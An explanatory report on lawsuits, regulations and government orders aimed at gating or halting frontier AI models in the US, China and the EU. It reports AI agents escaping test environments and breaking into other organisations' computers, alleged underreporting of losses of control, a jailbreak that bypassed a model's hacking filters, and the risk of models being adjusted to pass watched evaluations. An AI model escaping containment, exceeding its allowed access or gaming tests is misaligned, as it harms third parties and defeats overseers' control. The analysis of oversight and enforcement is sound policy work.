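In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, seeking to hold Altman personally liable. The state also asked for a finding that marketing and distributing ChatGPT in Florida was a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the community's health, safety or property (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case moved to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

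On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In its motion, described in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state cites OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that broke into other organisations' computers. It also argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed restraint and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The court had not ruled by mid-November, more than six weeks later.

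Eight other states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. One order they want would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). Granting that order would create a conditional gate, but the judge would then need an accepted test of alignment, which researchers don't have.

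California's suit, filed on 16 November, has a firmer factual basis. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes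 after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

California wants OpenAI to end the alleged practices, give up the profits from them, and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. An injunction on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty, and could delay a release even though the state is not asking for a general halt.

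### The November 2026 suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI went further by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). By the next day, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny.

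The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" under this statute if it breaks some other law, so the plaintiffs can borrow the rules on public nuisance. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
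- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer may lose control of

Only the fourth clearly describes something the law already prohibits. For the others, the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that the danger itself makes the practice unfair or a nuisance.

The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. A private plaintiff under the statute must have lost money or property because of the practice, and the nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided it did not do so just to bring a lawsuit.

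A preliminary injunction would be much harder to get. Judge Richard Posner expressed the basic trade-off as a formula in a 1986 federal case, *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*. A court should grant the injunction if

P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

Here P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff without an injunction, and H<sub>d</sub> is the irreparable harm to the defendant with one. Californian judges don't have to use the formula, but it shows how hard such a case would be to decide. Suppose the nonprofits have a 5% chance of winning and a freeze until trial would cost the companies $50 billion. The harm to the plaintiffs, which here stands for harm to the public, would have to exceed 19 times that, or $950 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a 1% chance of one before the trial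 is an expected loss of $1 trillion, which narrowly justifies the injunction. A 0.9% chance would not, and no expert witness could reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

Judges are also unlikely to let the size of a disaster make up for its low probability, because anyone who could describe a terrible enough outcome could then halt almost anything. The federal requirement that harm be likely prevents this. California's more flexible approach gives the nonprofits slightly more room, but a freeze would cause the companies immediate and certain losses. The four nonprofits could not afford a bond covering even a small fraction of those losses.

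A judge might also decline to rule on a question of national policy. California courts can refuse to apply the Unfair Competition Law when that would mean settling complex economic policy that belongs to legislators or specialist agencies. A judge who issued the order would have to define a "new model" and supervise five technically complex companies without an expert staff. The incidents in the complaint's opening pages involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, so they are poor evidence for freezing work at Google or Meta.

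To show that the danger is real, the plaintiffs rely mainly on the defendants' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Such statements make it hard for the company to argue in court that the danger is imaginary, but it could argue that Amodei's estimate concerns the whole future of AI, not the months before a trial, and that a company can warn of a danger while believing it is taking reasonable precautions. The plaintiffs counter that no reliable method of control exists, that agents are already breaking the law, and that today's systems are "the least capable they will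 ever be".

### Can these laws reach a danger that has not yet caused harm?

The orders that actually took effect rested on much more familiar wrongs.

| Order | Where it applied | Wrong the authority named | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy | Unlawful use of personal data | Returned after four weeks, on conditions |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Italy | Unlawful use of personal data | Website stayed reachable |
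| Grok, 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines | Sexual images made without consent | Returned within about three weeks, after new restrictions or promises |
| Everalbum, 2021 | The company | Deception about photos and facial recognition | Company had to delete the models |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | The company's security systems | Unfair use of facial recognition | Five-year ban |

The ChatGPT and Grok orders worked much like conditional gates imposed after launch, as did the grounding of the 737 MAX. In the two AI cases, each authority knew what it wanted changed, and the company could make the change in weeks. If officials discovered that a model could help people build biological weapons, they might not be able to specify a fix, so a stop could last much longer.

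None of these laws strictly requires the authority to wait for an injury before acting. The GDPR also includes a short waiting period for companies whose own assessment finds a high risk that they can't reduce. They must consult the data protection authority before they start processing personal data, and the authority has eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in complex cases. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot after the Irish authority said it had not received the company's assessment. Google made changes and launched Bard a month later. But the authority has to connect the danger to the processing of personal data, so a developer could comply fully with the GDPR and still release a model that helps criminals attack power grids.

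American consumer law covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, and California's statute covers companies that propose to violate it. Courts can also stop a nuisance in advance. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a chemical waste dump and required the operator to dig up the waste, even though there had been no serious leak. The dump had a state permit, but it lay above an abandoned coal mine, and experts explained how the ground would sink and let the chemicals out. The court found harm highly probable.

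In 2010 a US appeals court rejected a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the plaintiffs feared might destroy the Earth. The court ruled that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue. That rule binds federal courts but not California's, though a California judge may have the same doubts about the evidence.

The evidence of danger from frontier AI is stronger than it was for the collider but weaker than it was for the dump. Agents have already escaped and attacked other companies' computers, so a court would not be relying on speculation alone, but experts can't trace the path from those attacks to a global catastrophe as they could trace chemicals through sinking ground. Judges also usually fit an injunction to the wrong that the plaintiff has proved. Proof that OpenAI let agents escape would support an order to contain and monitor its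 tests, which California is seeking, but would not by itself justify stopping five companies from building new models.

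## Market entry in China and the European Union

China and the European Union have both passed rules specifically for AI models, so regulators there don't have to rely on data protection or nuisance law to control a model. A Chinese company needs the regulator's agreement before it opens a chatbot to the public. In the EU, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough to sell, but the European Commission can later tell it to restrict or withdraw the model.

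### Which services need approval in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company or university that does not offer its technology to the public there is exempt, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without filing anything.

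Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". A 2018 rule applies that phrase to forums, chat groups, live streams and other services that let the public express opinions or that could mobilise people. Regulators have interpreted the phrase broadly enough to cover almost every general-purpose chatbot. An app that merely calls a model another company has filed needs only a simpler registration with the provincial regulator.

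In practice, Chinese regulators expect a generative AI company to finish the Article 17 process before it launches, though the written rules barely restrict release. For the filing, Article 17 refers to a rule on recommendation algorithms that gives companies until ten working days after launch. Baidu kept its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in limited testing for more than five months and opened it to everyone on 31 August 2023, after regulators had cleared it along with several competitors.

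### From application to filing number

The company first assesses the security of its service or hires someone to do so. It then applies to the cyberspace administration of its province. It submits an application form, a report of the assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords, and the questions it used to test the model.

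Provincial officials check the documents and test the service. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which does its own review and makes the final decision. An approved service gets a filing number, which the provider must display to users, and the CAC adds the service to a public list.

Chinese lawyers and filing agents usually tell clients to expect the process to take three to six months, including time to correct problems. A company can't treat the regulator's silence as consent. The process is therefore a conditional gate, although its official name, "filing", suggests that a company only has to submit paperwork.

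The CAC's list had 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Most are not frontier models, and many serve a single industry. The figures show that China can run a gate at scale, but the CAC doesn't publish refusals or abandoned applications, so outsiders can't tell how often the gate keeps a model off the market.

### What the Chinese test measures

The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge applications, so companies treat it as compulsory. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government or split the country. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

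The company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. It then samples from each set of questions and from its training data.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the general questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
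| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The limit on refusals is needed because a model could most easily pass a censorship test by refusing every question that mentions politics. The questions that a model should answer therefore include ones on China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The limit discourages excessive caution in a model, as a cap on safe models wrongly held back from release would in a regulator.

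An average pass mark suits some risks better than others. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the more sensitive risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on one such risk, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 on that risk. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5%. That might be tolerable if the failures were rude remarks, but a single correct answer about making a nerve agent could cause a disaster. The regulators' own tests may be stricter, but they are not public.

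None of the standard's 31 risks specifically covers helping someone build a biological weapon, hacking without human help or escaping human control, though instructions for an attack would presumably fail under the headings on national security and terrorism. The February 2024 technical document that the standard replaced told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for its use in making malware or weapons, but it set no test for any of this. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons at more length, but it is only guidance. Asking a chatbot 1,000 separate questions also won't show what it would do as an agent with internet access and several hours to work.

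Some Chinese researchers want to go further. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, but it does not represent any company's or country's position. If the Chinese government accepted the idea, it would need a test of dangerous capabilities that works, but it would have less to build than most governments because it already has a regulator that can keep a service from launching, and it could change the existing test by amending a standard.

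After approving a service, officials can still order the provider to correct a violation, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Local regulators have already made unfiled services stop. Under the standard, providers are expected to repeat the security assessment after a major update, but they can do it themselves, so a model could change a great deal between official reviews.

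### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed a separate gate for AI technology leaving the country. The draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the rules would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to install a model in a data centre in Singapore, but not to serve customers in Singapore from a data centre in Shanghai.

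The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A new open model's weights are not public until its developer posts them, so the developer may need the simplified licence to do so. If so, the ministry would gain a say over the release of China's best open models, which foreign companies now download freely.

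The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls aimed partly to prevent misuse. The controls were still a draft in early December, but ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list comes into force.

### What the EU requires of the riskiest models

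The EU's AI Act puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. It adds others for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model above the 10^25-operation threshold has this risk, and the European Commission can designate smaller models as having it too. According to the Commission's guidance, the rules apply wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

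A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. This often means notifying during training. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The notice doesn't start a waiting period, so a provider that has met its other duties can launch without waiting for a reply.

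Article 55 contains the main safety duties. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms of concern, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU rules therefore directly target the catastrophic risks that China's standard mostly leaves out.

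The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

### The developer's own decision to launch

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

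Signatories write a framework that defines risk tiers, in measurable terms where possible, and explains which tiers are acceptable. Before launch, they test the model and estimate its risks. They must leave a safety margin in case their tests miss something or their safeguards fail. They may launch only if they judge the risks acceptable. If not, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market, and reassess it.

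Companies that follow the code set out the result in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have it by the time the model goes on sale, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to send the full one. The code doesn't require the AI Office to read or approve the report before the launch.

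The code also gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment.

All this amounts to a conditional gate that the developer controls. The developer has a conflict of interest, because it profits from the launch and also decides what risk is acceptable. But it has to send its written reasons to a regulator, who can use them against it later. That gives its safety staff an argument they wouldn't otherwise have when colleagues want to launch early. A gate run by officials would remove the conflict of interest, but the officials would need a good enough test of their own, and the EU avoided having to produce one.

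### From a document request to a recall

Suppose Larch, the invented company, has annual turnover of €3 billion and has trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission, judges the risk acceptable, submits its model report and launches across the EU on 1 March. In April, security researchers find that the model can break into hospital networks with very little help.

The AI Office could learn about this in several ways. Larch might report an incident, or an employee might use the office's whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on Larch's model can complain through a separate channel. The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also send the office a formal alert.

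The office starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91, in the European Commission's text, it can demand Larch's test results and anything else it needs to assess whether the company has complied. It must say why it wants them and set a deadline. Larch can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers, even if the model is safe. The documents show that Larch tested the model's hacking skills without giving it the tools real hackers use.

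The next step is an evaluation, which Article 92, as published by the European Commission, allows if the documents are insufficient or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the office to ask for as much access as Larch's employees have, including to the weights. The office can bring in outside experts after checking, among other things, their contracts with Larch over the previous 12 months. It can also make Larch turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed this rule because a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them.

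The evaluators confirm the researchers' findings. The office may now open a dialogue with Larch, which might offer to block hacking requests and check the identity of customers who need such help for security work. If the Commission finds the offer adequate, it can make it binding and close the case, and the model stays on sale. If Larch offers nothing useful, the Commission can request specific safeguards or request that Larch restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

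In the European Commission's text of Article 93, a request for safeguards against a systemic risk needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a request to withdraw the model, which is far more drastic, only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still evaluate the model first, since a court would want to know why a milder measure wasn't enough.

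Larch has some protection before the request takes effect. *Article 94* gives it the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on checking products for sale. The Commission must state its reasons and tell Larch how to appeal. It must normally give Larch at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in an urgent case it can act at once and hear the company afterwards.

If Larch still refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, in this case €90 million. Before doing so, the Commission must send Larch its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If Larch earns €15 million a month from the model in Europe, six months of sales would cover the maximum fine. The European Commission's text of Article 101 mentions periodic penalties, which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but only in a sentence about how to set the amount, so it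 doesn't clearly give the Commission power to impose them. The Commission could perhaps fine Larch again for continuing to disobey, but no court has considered this.

So the EU can tell a company to withdraw a model, but its means of enforcement are weaker than the word "recall" suggests. Larch would have other reasons to obey. Its European customers include banks and hospitals, which would be reluctant to use a model that the Commission had told Larch to withdraw, and if Larch plans to stay in Europe, it will have to deal with the same regulator over its next model.

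Staffing also limits the Commission. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission can bring in outside experts, but a model stays on sale in the EU during the review, whereas a shortage of examiners in China would keep it off the market.

### A faster route

The procedure would be far too slow if Larch's model were helping criminals to shut down hospitals that week. But Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. These measures include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that on a first look at the evidence the company appears to have broken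 the Act.

This provision is the EU's nearest equivalent to a hard stop, and its wording is broad enough to cover a model that hasn't launched yet. Article 5 sets no limit on how long such an order can last. The Future of Life Institute strongly supported the provision when the regulation was still a draft.

The order's legal basis may be weak, however. The European Parliament and member states wrote the power to order interim measures into the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms. For the AI Act, that power appears only in an implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted under its authority to set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings. A developer could argue that an order taking its model off the market goes well beyond such arrangements. Article 101 of the Act also does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine, although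 the Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying violation. The first company to receive such an order would have good reason to challenge it in court on these points.

The Act also bans some uses of AI. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have covered AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The AI Office enforces them when the same company provides both the model and the product built on it. In a case like Grok's, European officials would now have a rule that deals directly with the images. But the bans apply only to particular kinds of system, so officials couldn't use them to block a general-purpose model because of its hacking skills.

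### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the Commission's new powers concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August 2026, a few weeks after the escapes, the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies had received the demands.

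By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission wanted to know whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of and whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

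On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also co-led the World Internet Conference report. Virkkunen said the same day that the existing law was adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

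On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Publicly, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. An investigation wouldn't by itself take any model off the market, and the Commission can evaluate a model or request its withdrawal without first opening one.

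### Does the AI Act cover an escape during testing?

The Commission has to show that the Act applied before it can fine either company for the escapes. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as the main legal question, and several lawyers doubt that the Act applied.

Their case rests on the EU AI Act's exemptions for research. One covers models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and another, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, that also excludes models used only for research and prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion would seem to cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory test, regardless of the damage it does.

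The Commission has several possible replies. One is that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real computers. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to leave, so this argument would treat an accident as a test.

A better argument rests on the models the companies sell, because the recital also makes clear that a provider must comply with the Act once a model goes on the market. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a model's life begins with its main training run and that later development by the same provider is part of the same model. If so, a provider that sells a model must have assessed the risks it found while testing that model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment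 during internal research. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, which the EU's courts can reject.

The outcome may therefore depend on which model escaped. The Commission has a reasonable case if the model was already on sale or went on sale later. Its case would be much weaker for an experimental model that the company never intended to release. Even then, the Commission could use the escape as evidence about the company's other models, for instance if the same weak containment had made their test results unreliable.

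Withdrawal would be an awkward remedy in either case, because taking a finished model away from customers does not secure the laboratory where the next one is being tested. Binding commitments on containment would fit the problem better. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the Act, or any interim order to keep one off the market.

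## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. When federal officials decided in June 2026 that two Anthropic models were too dangerous to leave on sale, they used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department had applied these rules to AI mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips, and had never used them to cut off access to a model.

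### The shutdown and the return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable was for the general public, and its filters passed hacking-related requests to an older model. Mythos had fewer filters and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the launch several times and the government had not objected.

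On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1pm in Washington, according to the source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The models stayed online. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10pm.

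The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access, and did not mention a general shutdown. But according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back online for a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed offline. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back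 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

Even then, the government kept some influence over access to Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still coordinating with officials on when its other partners, including foreign ones, could get the model.

### How a private letter can impose a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which list goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to export. BIS normally changes the list by publishing a rule, but it can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular item. This is called an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments.

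BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually to restrict sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that a public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign customer.

Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the statutory power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models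 being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters via Miami Herald, 2026).

Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Under this rule, a California laboratory that shows restricted chip designs to a French engineer has exported them to France. The rule doesn't apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

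The letter formally created a conditional gate, since Anthropic could apply for a licence, but in practice it was a hard stop followed by a gate whose condition nobody had written down. It also reversed the default, so that from 5:21pm on 12 June the models would stay off sale, rather than on sale, if the government did nothing.

### Why a limit on foreigners shut out Americans too

Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text Bloomberg obtained, reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Neither a Canadian student in Boston nor an American on holiday in Rome could use Fable. Only US citizens and permanent residents who were in the country could still use the models.

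Anthropic had no reliable way to identify foreign users. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, unless a VPN disguises it, but it doesn't show citizenship. If Fable had had 100 million foreign users, a check that caught 99% of them would still have let a million through. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and civil penalties under export law don't depend on intent. The order also took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build an identity check. The only safe way to comply was to cut off everyone.

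The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company presumably needed to repair the safeguards. The letter of 26 June avoided the problem of nationality by naming organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it exempted foreign nationals who worked for a listed organisation or for Anthropic. Listing organisations suits a model with a hundred known customers, but not one that hundreds of millions of people can use.

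### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through Fable's safeguards, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". On this account, the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

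Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. The bypass had got Fable to do some routine security work that its filters should have blocked, and the weaknesses Fable found were minor and already known. When the company later ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same weaknesses. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from the previous year.

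The two sides disagreed most sharply about whether the bypass gave the public Mythos's rare abilities or only ordinary ones. Administration officials told Fox Business that it opened Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it exposed none that were unique to Mythos. If the bypass gave only ordinary abilities, taking Fable down did little for security, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

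The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point. Anthropic named the models it compared in its tests, while the government published no results. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she wasn't a neutral reviewer, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company's position. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed both versions were extraordinarily strong. However, the official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had rejected the company's first fixes, so the agency evidently thought something needed repairing.

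It is harder to tell how far Anthropic cooperated, because most of the evidence comes from unnamed people on each side. Sources on both sides agree that Anthropic left the models up when officials asked it to withdraw them. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their initial call. If so, Anthropic could not have repaired the fault in 90 minutes, but it could have switched Fable off while it found out what the fault was. Officials saw its failure to do so as overconfidence.

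Anthropic eventually added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government also got other concessions. DW reported that the letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with officials. Anthropic also offered federal testers more access to future models and their safeguards before release.

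### Is using a model an export?

The order was based on the assumption that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner types a question into Fable. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control.

| What Commerce would be controlling | Whom it would affect | How well export law covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them | Well |
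| Answers that help someone develop or use controlled items, such as hacking tools | Foreign users who get such answers | Arguably |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Doubtfully |

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a rule covering only weights would have left Fable online for the public but affected Anthropic's foreign researchers.

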